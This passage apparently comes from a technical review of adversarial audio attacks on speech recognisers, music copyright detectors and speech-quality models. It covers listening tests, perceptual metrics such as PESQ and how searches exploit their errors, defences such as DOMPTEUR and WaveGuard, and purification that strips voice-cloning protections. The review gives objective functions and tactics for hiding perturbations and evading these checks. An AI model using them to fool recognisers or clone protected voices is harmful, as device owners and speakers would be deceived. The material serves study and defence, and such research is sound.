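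*GhostPrefix* (2026) tried to remove the expectation by telling listeners that all the clips were ordinary recordings. Its attack plays a short sound before a person speaks. Twenty people heard these sounds mixed with traffic, alarms and door knocks, and rated how natural and how unusual each one was. This is a fair test of whether an attack is inconspicuous, but not of whether a perturbation is imperceptible, because listeners are meant to hear the sound without finding it unusual.

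### Victims have no original to compare

Schönherr and colleagues point out in response to their MUSHRA results that a real victim normally doesn't know the original recording. The Lingvo researchers likewise consider their single-file test the most representative of an actual attack. This is reasonable, and it makes the 23 per cent in that test more relevant to a smart-speaker owner than the 66 per cent in the pair choice. But it supports only the weaker claim that the attack is inconspicuous.

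Even that claim is false for many of the attacks. Ettenhofer and colleagues' listeners heard no original in the single-file test but still found fault with 64 per cent of the masked examples. An average of 44 per cent of listeners reported something abnormal in Yakura and Sakuma's six clips, but the test included no unaltered music, so this figure can't show how audible the perturbations were. The sensitivity index d′ would be 1.1 if 10 per cent of people reported something abnormal in the untouched clips, but only 0.1 if 40 per cent did.

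Vadillo and Santana suggest that listeners may find it harder to call a piece of music unnatural than a spoken command, but their own test used one-second commands. SoS-VO's *Seeking a Way of Preventing Audio Models for AI Machine Learning*, a news summary of the paper's later journal version, lists 36 listeners, twice as many as in the first version.

Some listeners do have a reference to compare with. A person may know a popular song well enough to notice that it sounds wrong, and an investigator may be able to find the published recording. If an attack alters only part of a clip, the rest serves as a reference, so a hiss that starts halfway through a sentence could be easier to notice than one present from the beginning.

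A broadcast attack also has to go unnoticed by many people at once. Yakura and Sakuma imagine an attacker who takes over the loudspeakers of a business complex. If each listener independently has a 5 per cent chance of noticing something odd, the chance that at least one of 100 listeners does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. A listener who notices may still do nothing if the noise could pass for a poor connection.

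## How well do automatic metrics predict what listeners hear?

Automatic metrics can rank recordings with ordinary noise fairly well by how bad they sound to people. They do much worse when the recordings have different kinds of distortion, and worse still when a search could exploit the metric. Researchers use them anyway because listening tests take time and money. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020) gave this reason for judging their attacks by PESQ, although they accepted that human judges could be more accurate.

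### Metrics computed from the two signals

Segmental SNR computes the SNR of each short frame and averages the results in decibels. Programs usually limit each frame's value, often to between −10 and 35 dB, so that silent frames don't dominate the average.

Segmental SNR depends on when the noise occurs, whereas ordinary SNR does not. Suppose a clip is half speech at 70 dB and half near-silent pause, with a steady noise of 40 dB throughout. The ordinary SNR is 27 dB. Segmental SNR is 30 dB in the speech and −10 dB in the pause, for an average of 10 dB. If an attacker moves all the noise energy under the speech, the ordinary SNR stays at 27 dB, but segmental SNR rises to 31 dB. Segmental SNR still doesn't measure which frequencies the noise occupies.

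Log-spectral distance compares the two spectra bin by bin. For one frame with K bins, it is

LSD = √((1 / K) · Σ (L(k) − L′(k))²)

where L and L′ are the levels of the original and altered sound in decibels. The result for a clip is the average over its frames. This measure has no threshold of hearing. If a perturbation raises half the bins in a silent frame from −40 to −20 dB, nobody will hear the change, but the frame's distance is 14 dB. Doubling the amplitude of the whole recording gives only 6 dB.

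### Two scales called PESQ

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) published PESQ in 2001 to predict how listeners would rate speech sent over a telephone network. The program filters the original and the degraded recording as a handset would, estimates how loud each part would sound, and combines the audible differences into a score. *Voice Signal Processing for Machine Learning. The Case of Speaker Isolation* (2024) explains that engineers tuned the parameters until the scores matched the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings. It gives PESQ's range as −0.5 to 4.5, with values below 1 very rare.

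That is the range of the raw score. Listeners rate speech from 1 to 5, so in 2003 the ITU added a formula that converts a raw score r to their scale:

MOS-LQO = 0.999 + 4 / (1 + exp(4.6607 − 1.4945 · r))

| Raw score | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted score | 1.16 | 1.63 | 2.82 | 4.15 | 4.55 |

The converted score ranges from 1.02 to 4.55. A wideband version from 2005 uses its own filter and formula, and ranges from 1.04 to 4.64. Papers call the raw, converted and wideband scores "PESQ" and sometimes confuse them. For example, Jati and colleagues describe PESQ as a mean opinion score between −0.5 and 4.5, but a mean opinion score is an average of ratings from 1 to 5, so it can't be negative.

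The choice of PESQ version can change a result substantially. In *Navigating PESQ*, Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets (2025) computed raw and wideband scores for the same audio files and found differences of up to 1.86 points. An error in the wideband filter, which the ITU acknowledged in 2018, also lowered scores by an estimated 0.8 points on average. Torcoli and colleagues found no public program that included the correction, so they released one. The ITU withdrew PESQ in 2018 in favour of POLQA, but a Google Scholar search for 2024 still returned over 4,600 results for PESQ and just over 100 for POLQA.

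The older versions are a particular problem for adversarial audio because they strongly weaken everything below 300 Hz and above 3,100 Hz, as a telephone does. A hiss at 4 kHz therefore has little effect on the score, even though people hear best near that frequency.

PESQ predicts listeners' ratings reasonably well within its intended field. Torcoli and colleagues compared wideband PESQ scores with ratings from two listening tests of software that makes speech stand out from music and effects. The Pearson correlation was between 0.73 and 0.85, where 1 means that all points lie on a rising straight line and 0 means that there is no linear relation.

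### Metrics learned from data

Other metrics are trained on listeners' judgements. In *A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences*, Manocha, Finkelstein and colleagues (2020) asked online listeners whether two recordings were identical. They varied the strength of noise, echo and compression to find the just-noticeable difference (JND), the smallest change a listener can detect. They then trained a neural network to compute a distance between recordings that predicts the listeners' answers. This distance is the JND score in the evaluation of FoolHD. It suits adversarial audio better than PESQ in one respect, because it predicts whether people hear a difference rather than how good the speech sounds.

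NISQA is a neural network that predicts speech quality from the altered recording alone. Because it doesn't use the original, it can't measure how much an attack has changed the sound, and a clean recording of a different sentence could receive a perfect score.

Embedding distances use a network trained for some other task, such as recognising sounds. The network turns each short stretch of audio into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the metric compares these lists. The Fréchet audio distance (FAD), which researchers often use to judge computer-generated music, fits a normal distribution to each set of embeddings and computes

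FAD = ‖μ − μ′‖² + tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2 · (ΣΣ′)^½)

Here μ and μ′ are the means, Σ and Σ′ are the covariance matrices, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. None of these depends on the order of the embeddings, so the distance between a set of embeddings and the same set reordered is zero.

### Checking the metrics on music

*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* includes a large comparison of metrics with listeners. The researchers took ten-second clips from 1,000 tracks and altered them in six ways: adding one of two kinds of broadband noise, adding noise in one Bark band, shifting the pitch, changing the speed, or reducing the difference between loud and quiet passages. This gave 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips.

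The 200 volunteers, 50 of whom had a background in music, used their own headphones. At least five volunteers rated each pair from 1 (identical) to 5 (dissimilar). In a second test, volunteers heard two altered versions of the same clip and chose the one closer to the original. Each version's score was the number of times volunteers chose it.

The researchers used Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of two sets of scores. It is 1 if the orders match and 0 if they are unrelated. Correlations with the raw ratings ranged from 0.18 for SNR to 0.35 for FAD with embeddings from MERT, a network trained on music. The same FAD also had the highest correlation with the paired choices, at 0.44. The table shows correlations with the paired choices on the fifth of the data that the researchers set aside for testing.

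| Metric | Spearman correlation with paired choices |
|---|---|
| NOMAD, a learned metric for speech | 0.21 |
| CDPAM, a successor to the JND metric | 0.22 |
| SNR | 0.26 |
| PEMO-Q, a psychoacoustic model | 0.31 |
| Log-spectral distance | 0.32 |
| FAD with MERT embeddings | 0.44 |
| PAMT, the study's own metric | 0.65 |

These numbers probably understate how well the metrics could do on noise alone. A slight change of speed shifts the waveform so much that subtracting the altered version from the original leaves a signal about as strong as the music. SNR is therefore almost the same for a 1 per cent change as for a 20 per cent change. The human scores are also imprecise. The 45,000 choices provide one vote for each pair of versions, and each version was in only five comparisons, so even an ideal metric would score below 1.

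PAMT has a large lead over the other metrics, but that lead comes from the kinds of distortion PAMT was trained on. Training pulls the embeddings of an original clip and its altered version together. The paper calls these alterations imperceptible, yet they include pitch shifts of up to five semitones, which most people would notice at once. During training, PAMT also receives the type and strength of each distortion, which nobody would know for an unfamiliar attack. The researchers chose distortions to imitate attacks, but none of the 18,000 altered clips came from an actual attack, so the study can't show how any of these metrics would rank perturbations optimised by a search.

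### Fitting a metric to listeners

Duan, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Perception-Aware Attack*, fitted a metric to people's ratings and used it to design an attack. They altered 60 five-second music clips by adding bursts of noise or extra musical notes. Thirty-five students rated how far each altered clip departed from the original, from 0 (perfect) to 5 (very noisy).

The researchers then measured how much four properties of each clip had changed: pitch, rhythm, timbre (from MFCCs) and loudness. They tried five statistical methods for predicting the average rating from these measurements. The best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its mean squared error was 0.15, compared with 0.86 for the next best method. Loudness mattered most, since leaving it out more than doubled the error. Leaving out rhythm hardly changed it.

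The prediction, called qDev, had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with the ratings, compared with 0.39 for the L2 norm, 0.09 for the max-norm and 0.01 for SNR. However, 60 clips is a small sample for a general model of hearing. *MAIA* (2025), which presents a different attack on music software, says that relying on subjective ratings could limit how far the approach generalises.

A high correlation over the whole scale can also hide weak performance on imperceptible changes. If true ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 5 and the metric's errors were the size that Duan and colleagues report, the correlation would be about 0.96. Among clips with true ratings between 0 and 1, the range for imperceptible changes, the same errors would reduce it to about 0.6. The 0.96 mostly reflects the easier task of telling slight changes from severe ones.

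The attack aims to stop YouTube's copyright detector from recognising a song. It minimises qDev while requiring that the detector fail, and builds the perturbation from extra instruments playing the song's own notes. This keeps pitch and rhythm close to the original while changing the timbre. In one example, an added instrument had a lower qDev than random noise (2.23 versus 3.86), even though the instrument changed the loudness more.

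Duan and colleagues report better perceptual quality for their attack than for an earlier one that limited a norm of the perturbation. But on their scale, a rating between 2 and 3 means listeners notice the change. So the instrument in the example is perceptible even according to the metric, though someone who didn't know the song might take it for part of the arrangement.

### Different sounds, different winners

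A second study by the same group, *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (Duan, Qu and colleagues, 2023), shows how much the type of sound matters. The researchers altered speech with three kinds of carrier, their term for the sound or change that makes up the perturbation: noise, environmental sounds such as wind or traffic, and changes to the pitch or speed of the voice itself. Thirty students rated 90 clips, 30 for each carrier, from 1 (the speakers sound very different) to 7 (very similar).

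The table gives Spearman's correlation with these ratings. A good distance measure should have a correlation near −1, because a larger distance should mean less similarity. The harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the regular, tone-like part of a voice with the rest. The fitted score uses the same method as qDev but was trained on speech.

| Metric | Noise | Environmental sounds | Pitch and speed | All clips |
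|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | −0.93 | −0.28 | −0.10 | −0.37 |
| Max-norm | −0.92 | −0.48 | −0.01 | −0.46 |
| SNR | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| NISQA | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Fitted score | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

For ordinary noise, the L2 norm and max-norm predict listeners' ratings better than every other metric, including the fitted score. They fail on the other carriers, where a perturbation's energy is a poor guide to how the result sounds. Environmental sounds and altered voices even received better ratings at SNRs of 10 to 15 dB than at 15 to 20 dB.

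NISQA predicted listeners' ratings fairly well for two of the carriers but poorly for all the clips together. The same NISQA score can correspond to a high rating for one carrier and a low rating for another. This is to be expected, because NISQA measures quality and the listeners judged similarity. A voice shifted in pitch may be free of noise and still sound like someone else.

The low correlation of 0.40 between SNR and the ratings for noise is puzzling, because SNR should rank clips much as the L2 norm does unless the recordings differ greatly in volume. The paper also describes the ratings for noise as improving steadily with SNR, which is hard to reconcile with such a low correlation.

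The fitted score had an advantage because Duan and colleagues trained it on speech samples from their own study. Listeners rated whether two clips sounded like the same speaker, so someone who heard a faint hiss could still give a 7. The study is therefore better evidence of how metrics handle different kinds of change than of whether they can detect a barely audible one.

### One attack, opposite rankings

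Metrics can also give conflicting results for the same attack. In Schönherr and colleagues' Kaldi experiments, the successful examples had an average SNR 2.4 dB better with a 20 dB threshold allowance than with none, but φ, the average excess over the masking threshold, was 2.4 dB better without the allowance. The two measures come from different runs, since the φ values are from searches that stopped after 500 iterations whether or not they had succeeded.

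The listening test didn't settle which measure was right, since the ratings for these two settings did not differ significantly.

Ettenhofer and colleagues' listeners preferred the masked attack to the L2 attack, even though the masked attack's SNR was 15.6 dB lower. Ranking the two attacks by SNR would therefore have reversed the listeners' preference.

### Why good metrics fail under optimisation

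An adversarial search can exploit a metric's errors, just as it can exploit a masking threshold that is set too high. When a metric is used to rate codecs or background noise, its errors are partly random, and a high correlation with listeners' ratings means that they are usually small. But a search keeps the perturbation with the best score, so it tends to select perturbations whose audibility the metric underestimates.

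The instrument search in Duan and colleagues' 2022 attack shows how strong this selection can be. They can't compute gradients through qDev, so they propose trying every combination of ten instruments at fixed volume steps, which gives 92,378 mixes. A mean squared error of 0.15 corresponds to a typical error of 0.39 points. If all the mixes were equally audible and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the mix with the lowest qDev would sound about 1.7 points worse than its score indicates. Similar mixes have similar errors, so the real gap would be smaller, but it would still exceed the typical error.

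A gradient-based attack can exploit a metric far more thoroughly. Five seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second contain 80,000 adjustable values, and the attacker can use the gradient to find changes that help the attack without raising the metric. Manocha and colleagues present their metric's differentiability as an advantage because programs can train against it directly, but it also lets an attacker search for the metric's errors. PESQ is not differentiable, though researchers have built neural networks that approximate it.

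Research on removing noise from speech provides evidence that a metric can become less reliable when systems are optimised for it. Torcoli and colleagues compared PESQ with listeners' ratings of several noise-removal methods, one of which its developers had optimised for PESQ. The Pearson correlation was 0.28, compared with 0.73 to 0.85 in their other tests. They conclude that improvements in the score had not improved the sound. The tests covered different systems, so optimisation may not account for the whole drop. But Torcoli and colleagues also cite another report of systems with high PESQ scores and poor sound, *The PESQetarian* (2024), whose full title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

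Torcoli and colleagues describe a remedy that alternates between training the noise remover and retraining the network that estimates PESQ, so that the noise remover can't keep exploiting the same errors in the estimate. Retraining helps the network approximate PESQ but can't correct errors in PESQ itself.

An attack that only reports PESQ, without optimising it, avoids this direct selection. The risk returns if the researchers pick their settings by PESQ, or if the attack minimises something similar, such as FoolHD's MFCC penalty.

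### Fooling a quality model

A learned metric can itself be the target of an attack. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* describes an attack on DNSMOS P.835, a neural network that predicts three ratings from 1 to 5, for the speech, the background noise and the overall quality. The attack minimises

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₁ + 10 · ‖f(x + δ) − y‖₁

where F is the STFT, f is the quality model, y contains the false ratings that the attacker wants, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute differences. The attack also keeps the relative loudness of δ below −30 dB. In one example, the predicted ratings of a recording fell from 4.06, 4.16 and 3.73 to about 1 each, with a perturbation at −36 dB.

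In the researchers' same-or-different test, no more than ten of the 35 listeners reported a difference in any one pair of clips. Two pairs reached ten, and in one of them the clips were identical. This is good evidence that most people heard little or no difference.

The study's statistical test is weaker evidence. It assumes that guessing gives 15 correct answers out of 30 on average, and no listener scored above 17. But nine of the pairs were identical, so a listener who heard a difference in eight altered pairs and answered "identical" for the rest would also score 17. Eight guesses of "different" would all fall on altered pairs only 3.5 per cent of the time, whereas the study's formula gives 23 per cent for a score of 17. With 35 listeners, one such result could still be chance.

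The attack on DNSMOS sharply lowers the score while barely changing what people hear. An attacker who wants a speech recogniser to fail under a metric constraint needs the opposite error, in which the score stays good while the sound gets audibly worse. The experiment doesn't prove that DNSMOS makes this error, although the PESQ results show that such errors occur in practice.

Retraining the quality model on altered recordings with their original scores cut the average error by more than half. However, the researchers tested the retrained model on perturbations built for the old one, so a new search against the retrained model might find other weaknesses.

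### Customary cut-offs

Many papers treat an SNR of 20 dB as a dividing line. *SirenAttack* attributes the figure to the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry, a trade body for record companies, as the minimum for imperceptible noise, but argues that lower values are acceptable if people's perception doesn't suffer. Its attack on DeepSpeech averaged 18.72 dB on one speech collection, which the paper describes as less than 2 per cent distortion. That percentage refers to power, and in amplitude the perturbation is about 12 per cent as large as the speech.

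An SNR of 20 dB is neither necessary nor sufficient for inaudibility. In Ettenhofer and colleagues' single-file test, listeners found fault with 86 per cent of the L2 attacks, whose average SNR was above 22 dB. Conversely, Duan and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that adding a copy of the music to itself only makes it louder. The SNR is then 0 dB, but the quality of the music hardly changes.

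Very high SNRs are more informative. Jati and colleagues tested one attack with an SNR of about 75 dB. If speech plays at 65 dB, the perturbation is at −10 dB, which is below the threshold in quiet at every frequency, provided its energy is spread evenly over the clip. Another attack in the same study had an SNR of 40 dB, which would put the perturbation at 25 dB, and a listener might hear that during pauses in a quiet room.

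Jati and colleagues also describe a PESQ score above 4 as high audio quality. That is fair, but a recording can score 4 with a flaw that everyone hears, because 4 means "good" on the scale that listeners use and 5 means "excellent". The meaning of the cut-off also depends on the version of PESQ. A raw score of 4 becomes 4.15 after conversion, and the wideband score for the same file could differ from the raw score by more than a point.

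A paper that reports PESQ should therefore name the version and the program, as Torcoli and colleagues recommend. It should also give the score for ordinary noise at the same SNR, to show how much of the result comes from the design of the perturbation. Scores for the worst clips should appear alongside the averages, since one audible example in ten can expose an attacker. At least one metric should be kept out of both the search and the choice of settings.

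Automatic metrics don't replace listeners, but researchers don't need to test every clip on people. They can have listeners compare a random sample of the successful attacks with the originals, then publish how well the metric's scores correlate with the listeners' answers. If the metric ranks the sample much as listeners do, its scores for the remaining clips from the same attack are some evidence of what listeners would hear. Researchers need a new sample for a different attack or a stronger search against the same metric.

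## How do defenders use the same models of hearing?

Defenders can remove the parts of a recording that people can't hear, using the same masking threshold that attackers use to decide where to hide a perturbation. A recogniser should be able to transcribe the words without those parts. Suppose a filter g gave the same output for any two sounds that people can't tell apart. Then for any recording x and imperceptible perturbation δ, g(x + δ) would equal g(x), and a recogniser placed after the filter would receive the same input as it would for the clean recording.

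No filter can do this perfectly. Turning a recording up by 0.1 dB is inaudible, so g would have to give both versions the same output. The same applies to each further 0.1 dB, so after 400 steps, or 40 dB, g would give a whisper and a shout the same output. For some sounds, then, an inaudible change must alter a real filter's output. Still, a filter that is roughly right should remove most of what an attacker hides below the threshold.

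### What compression does to a hidden sound

When an MP3 encoder compresses audio, it rounds the values in each frequency band to multiples of a step size. It chooses the step size to keep the rounding noise near or below the masking threshold, so a perturbation that is also below the threshold is often smaller than the step.

If a simplified encoder rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 50, a perturbation that adds 10 to every value can either vanish or grow. An original value of 1,010 becomes 1,020, and both round to 1,000, so the perturbation vanishes. An original value of 1,020 becomes 1,030, but the first rounds to 1,000 and the second to 1,050, so the perturbation grows from 10 to 50. About one value in five jumps by 50, and the rest don't change. The encoder replaces a finely tuned pattern with scattered jumps that the attacker didn't choose, though it doesn't necessarily make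 the perturbation quieter.

An attacker who expects compression can make the perturbation louder so that it survives, as Carlini and Wagner did for MP3. A high bit rate also helps the attacker, because the encoder can then use smaller quantization steps.

### A recogniser trained on audible sound

In 2021, Eisenhofer and colleagues built a hearing model into Kaldi. They wanted any successful attack to be audible. They didn't expect to stop every attack, since someone who controls the input can always replace it with a recording of the command. Their modified recogniser, DOMPTEUR, removes two kinds of sound before the neural network receives the spectrum.

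The first is sound below the masking threshold. For frame n and frequency bin k, the program computes

M(n, k) = 0 if S(n, k) ≤ H(n, k) + Φ, and 1 otherwise

and multiplies the spectrum by M. S is the level of the incoming sound and H is the threshold from the MPEG-1 model. Φ is a margin in decibels that the defender chooses. (It has nothing to do with the Φ in the Kaldi attack, which stood for the room left below the threshold.) At Φ = 0, the filter removes only what the hearing model counts as inaudible. At Φ = 12, it also removes sounds up to 12 dB above the threshold, which people should be able to hear.

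The second is sound below 200 Hz or above 7,000 Hz. Kaldi normally receives everything up to 8,000 Hz, although the frequencies at both ends contribute little to speech.

Eisenhofer and colleagues then retrained Kaldi from scratch on about 81 hours of filtered recordings of people reading sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The table gives the WER on clean speech, so here a lower value means a better recogniser. They set the masking filter to Φ = 0.

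| Recogniser | Ordinary recordings | Recordings after the masking filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi | 5.90% | 8.74% |
| Retrained with the masking filter | 6.20% | 6.50% |
| Retrained with both filters | 6.33% | 6.10% |

Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that ordinary Kaldi relies heavily on sounds that people can't hear. That may be true, but ordinary Kaldi was also never trained on spectra with emptied bins, which produce extreme values when the program takes their logarithms. The models retrained on filtered recordings performed well on ordinary ones. The results are good evidence that a recogniser can work without inaudible sounds, but weaker evidence that ordinary Kaldi depended on them.

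On its own, the band-pass filter lowered the best WER from 5.90 to 5.55 per cent. Stronger masking reduced accuracy, and with both filters the WER reached 7.83 per cent at a margin of Φ = 14. Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend a margin of at least 12 against an attacker who knows the whole system. They say this raises the WER by at least 1.82 percentage points, or nearly a third more errors.

### Where the filter leaves room

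The filter keeps or deletes whole bins, so it cannot separate a perturbation from speech in the same bin. Suppose a bin contains speech at 60 dB and a perturbation at 45 dB, which is masked according to the model. Their sum is between 58.3 and 61.4 dB, well above the threshold, so the filter passes both. It removes a hidden sound only if everything else in that bin is inaudible too. Compression is more thorough here because it also rounds the loud values.

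Errors in the hearing model affect defenders and attackers differently. If the threshold is too high, an attacker who relies on it produces an audible perturbation, while a defender deletes some useful speech but loses no security. In the earlier example of a hiss under a steady whistle, the filter would remove much of the hiss even though people would probably hear it. A threshold that is too low is worse for the defender, because the filter then keeps sounds that nobody hears. This can happen just after a loud syllable if the model omits temporal masking. Raising Φ makes the filter remove some of these sounds.

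### What an informed attacker has to add

Eisenhofer and colleagues first ran the original masked attack on DOMPTEUR without adapting it, and it produced no working examples. They then gave the attacker full knowledge of both filters, so that the gradient passed through them. The attacker had 2,000 iterations to turn each of 50 short recordings into "send secret financial report". For each recording, they tried four step sizes and kept the successful example with the least noise.

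The table shows the segmental SNR, averaged over the successful attacks. The last column compares it with the masked attack on ordinary Kaldi.

| Target | Successes out of 50 | Segmental SNR | Added perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack without masking | 50 | 5.80 dB | 2.91 dB |
| Kaldi, masked attack | 37 | 8.71 dB | – |
| DOMPTEUR, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.36 dB | 5.35 dB |
| DOMPTEUR, Φ = 3 | 50 | 0.85 dB | 7.86 dB |
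| DOMPTEUR, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.71 dB | 13.42 dB |
| DOMPTEUR, Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.14 dB | 15.85 dB |
| DOMPTEUR, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.62 dB | 24.33 dB |
| DOMPTEUR, Φ = 14 | 0 | – | – |

The paper's headline result, an average of 24.33 dB of added perturbation at Φ = 12, is based on comparing two successful attacks with 37 on ordinary Kaldi. At Φ = 0, where the filter removes only inaudible sound, every attack succeeded with about 5 dB more noise. The figures for Φ = 6 are more informative than either extreme because 46 attacks succeeded and the perturbation was still 13 dB louder. Most of the protection therefore comes from removing sounds that people can hear.

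The zero at Φ = 14 shows only that this search failed. A recording of someone reading out the target sentence would presumably have worked. The program sets the gradient to zero in every bin that the filter deletes, so the search can't detect that a slightly louder sound in that bin would reach the recogniser. Larger steps can cross the filter's threshold by chance. At Φ = 6, only 10 of 50 attacks succeeded with the smallest step size, compared with 43 with the largest. A search that took account of sounds just above the threshold might find quieter examples.

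With music, the mildest filter gave little protection. At Φ = 0, all 50 attacks succeeded with a segmental SNR of 26.4 dB, compared with 23.3 dB for the unmasked attack on ordinary Kaldi. At Φ = 6, 45 attacks succeeded and the segmental SNR fell to 16.0 dB. Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that segmental SNR is higher for music because its level varies more, and that its perturbations are about as strong in absolute terms.

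The band-pass filter didn't make attacks much noisier either. With masking switched off, narrowing the band from 300–7,000 Hz to 300–3,000 Hz lowered the segmental SNR only from 7.8 to 7.3 dB, because the attacker moved the perturbation into the remaining band. But the number of successful attacks fell from 18 to 11 out of 20.

### Did listeners notice?

Eisenhofer and colleagues recruited 355 people online for a MUSHRA test. Each person rated six versions of six recordings, two each of speech, music and birdsong. The versions were the original, a deliberately noisy anchor, the masked attack on ordinary Kaldi, and attacks on DOMPTEUR with Φ at 0, 6 and 12. The version accounted for 76.5 per cent of the variation in ratings. The researchers conclude that listeners can easily tell the attacks on DOMPTEUR from both clean audio and attacks on Kaldi.

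The researchers chose the recordings with the cleanest attacks at Φ = 12, which was fair to the attacker. But the 76.5 per cent figure overstates the defence's effect, because it includes the original and the anchor, which were bound to differ. A careful listener could also detect the masked attack on Kaldi without the defence, as Schönherr and colleagues' own MUSHRA test had shown. DOMPTEUR made the perturbation obvious to every listener, at least at the higher settings.

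This protects a person who is in the room and can react. It does little for a phone in an empty house or a server that transcribes uploaded files, because nobody hears the noise.

### Comparing two transcripts

*WaveGuard*, also from 2021, avoids retraining. It transcribes a recording twice, once as received and once after a transformation, and flags the recording as adversarial if the two transcripts differ too much. The transformation can degrade the audio considerably because nobody has to listen to the result.

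The study tested five transformations. Three are simple: rounding each sample to 6 bits, lowering the sampling rate and raising it again, and turning down very low and very high frequencies. The fourth converts the sound to 80 mel energies per frame and rebuilds a waveform from them, which loses much the same detail as an MFCC calculation. The fifth, linear predictive coding (LPC), describes each 25-millisecond stretch as noise passed through a filter that models the vocal tract.

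All five transformations worked well against attackers who didn't know about the defence. For the masked attack on Lingvo, they classified between 99 and 100 per cent of clips correctly and recovered the original words better than for any other attack. In one example, the recogniser transcribed the altered file as "hey google", but after four of the five transformations it returned the true sentence, "this is no place for you". A perturbation that stays under the masking threshold is easy to remove while leaving the speech intact. The version of the attack built for simulated rooms was about as easy to detect, but the transformations rarely recovered the original words.

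The researchers then let an attacker on DeepSpeech optimise for both transcripts at once, by minimising

c · ‖δ‖₂² + ℓ(f(x + δ), t) + ℓ(f(g(x + δ)), t)

under a limit on the largest sample. In their runs they set c to zero, so only that limit restrained the noise. The table shows the loudness at which each detector broke down. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the detector finds a random attack more suspicious than a random clean clip, so 0.5 is guessing.

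| Transformation | Peak of δ (16-bit scale) | Relative loudness | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | −45.3 dB | – |
| Turning down low and high frequencies | 92 | −44.1 dB | 0.45 |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 215 | −36.7 dB | 0.11 |
| Lower sampling rate | 342 | −32.7 dB | 0.31 |
| LPC | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 0.21 |
| Mel energies and back | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 0.48 |

Filtering forced the attacker to raise the perturbation's level by barely 1 dB. The last two transformations forced an increase of about 30 dB, because the perturbation had to change the mel energies or the vocal-tract filter themselves, which carry most of the information that makes speech intelligible. When the perturbation's peak was limited to 500, the mel detector still classified 95.5 per cent of clips correctly.

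The researchers judged audibility by relative loudness, without listeners, and their attacker limited only the largest sample and did not try to mask the changes. In Ettenhofer and colleagues' listening test, masking mattered more than power, so an attack that combined masking with knowledge of the detector might be less noticeable than the −15 dB figure suggests.

DeepSpeech and Lingvo are now historical systems, but researchers still use WaveGuard's transformations as a standard test. In 2025, two groups applied them to recordings that speakers had altered to protect their own voices.

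### Perturbations that protect a voice

Software can now imitate a voice from a few seconds of speech. Some researchers propose that people add a perturbation to recordings before posting them, so that cloning software learns the wrong voice. The speaker then takes the attacker's role from earlier sections, while the person trying to clone the voice filters the audio to remove the perturbation. V-Cloak, a voice anonymiser from 2023, does something similar in real time.

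*E2E-VGuard* takes its masking settings from V-Cloak and minimises

ℓ_ASR + 500 · ℓ_voice + 0.005 · (ℓ_θ + ‖δ‖₂)

The first term makes a speech recogniser transcribe the wrong text, which matters because cloning services often use a recogniser to label their training data. The second disrupts the voice features that cloning software extracts. The last bracket combines the hinge loss on the masking threshold with the L2 norm. In its untargeted mode, the method also pushes the MFCCs of the two recordings apart, whereas the MFCC losses meant to preserve how a voice sounds keep them close.

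The protection was strong against GPT-SoVITS, an openly available cloning model. The similarity between the real voice and the clone fell from 0.69 to 0.12, and the researchers treat values below 0.25 as indicating different speakers. The clone also became hard to understand, and its WER rose from 3 to 66 per cent. On three commercial services, the average similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.20.

The perturbation was perceptible. It could change a sample by up to 8/255 of full scale, or 1,028 on the 16-bit scale, twice the level that the WaveGuard study calls fairly perceptible. In the untargeted mode, the SNR was 18.5 dB and PESQ only 1.95. Thirty-six listeners rated the protected speech 3.52 out of 5 and the originals 4.79. The researchers say they aim for normal usability and don't require the protected speech to be indistinguishable from the original, although they use the word "imperceptibility"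 elsewhere.

The perceptual terms helped. Without them, the audio had an SNR of 12.9 dB and a PESQ score of 1.54, and the protection was only a little stronger. But the experiment removed the masking loss and the L2 norm together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

### Purifying a protected recording

Anyone who wants to clone a protected voice can first try to clean the recording, which researchers call purification. The table shows E2E-VGuard's results for purifying recordings before training GPT-SoVITS on them. A lower WER and a higher similarity mean a better clone.

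| Processing of the protected recording | WER of the clone | Similarity to the real voice |
|---|---|---|
| None (two runs) | 66–69% | 0.07–0.12 |
| MP3 compression | 42% | 0.15 |
| Mel energies and back | 35% | 0.16 |
| Spectral gating, a simple noise remover | 32% | 0.25 |
| Neural noise remover | 23% | 0.24 |

Every method made the clone easier to understand, and noise removal brought its similarity to about 0.25. The researchers stress that the protection still holds. That is fair for these tools, but they did not use a cleaner designed for protected speech.

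Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *De-AntiFake*, testing three protections on several cloning models. One of the protections, VoiceGuard, uses a psychoacoustic model to hide the perturbation. The next table shows how often clones passed as the real speaker in two automatic voice checks, averaged over the cloning models. AudioPure is an existing purifier, and the last column shows results for a purifier that Fan and colleagues built to restore the features cloning software needs.

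| Protection | No purification | WaveGuard's transformation | AudioPure | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVC | 11%, 11% | 32%, 22% | 73%, 78% | 75%, 86% |
| AntiFake | 15%, 16% | 16%, 11% | 40%, 45% | 66%, 76% |
| VoiceGuard | 4%, 4% | 26%, 13% | 66%, 71% | 72%, 83% |

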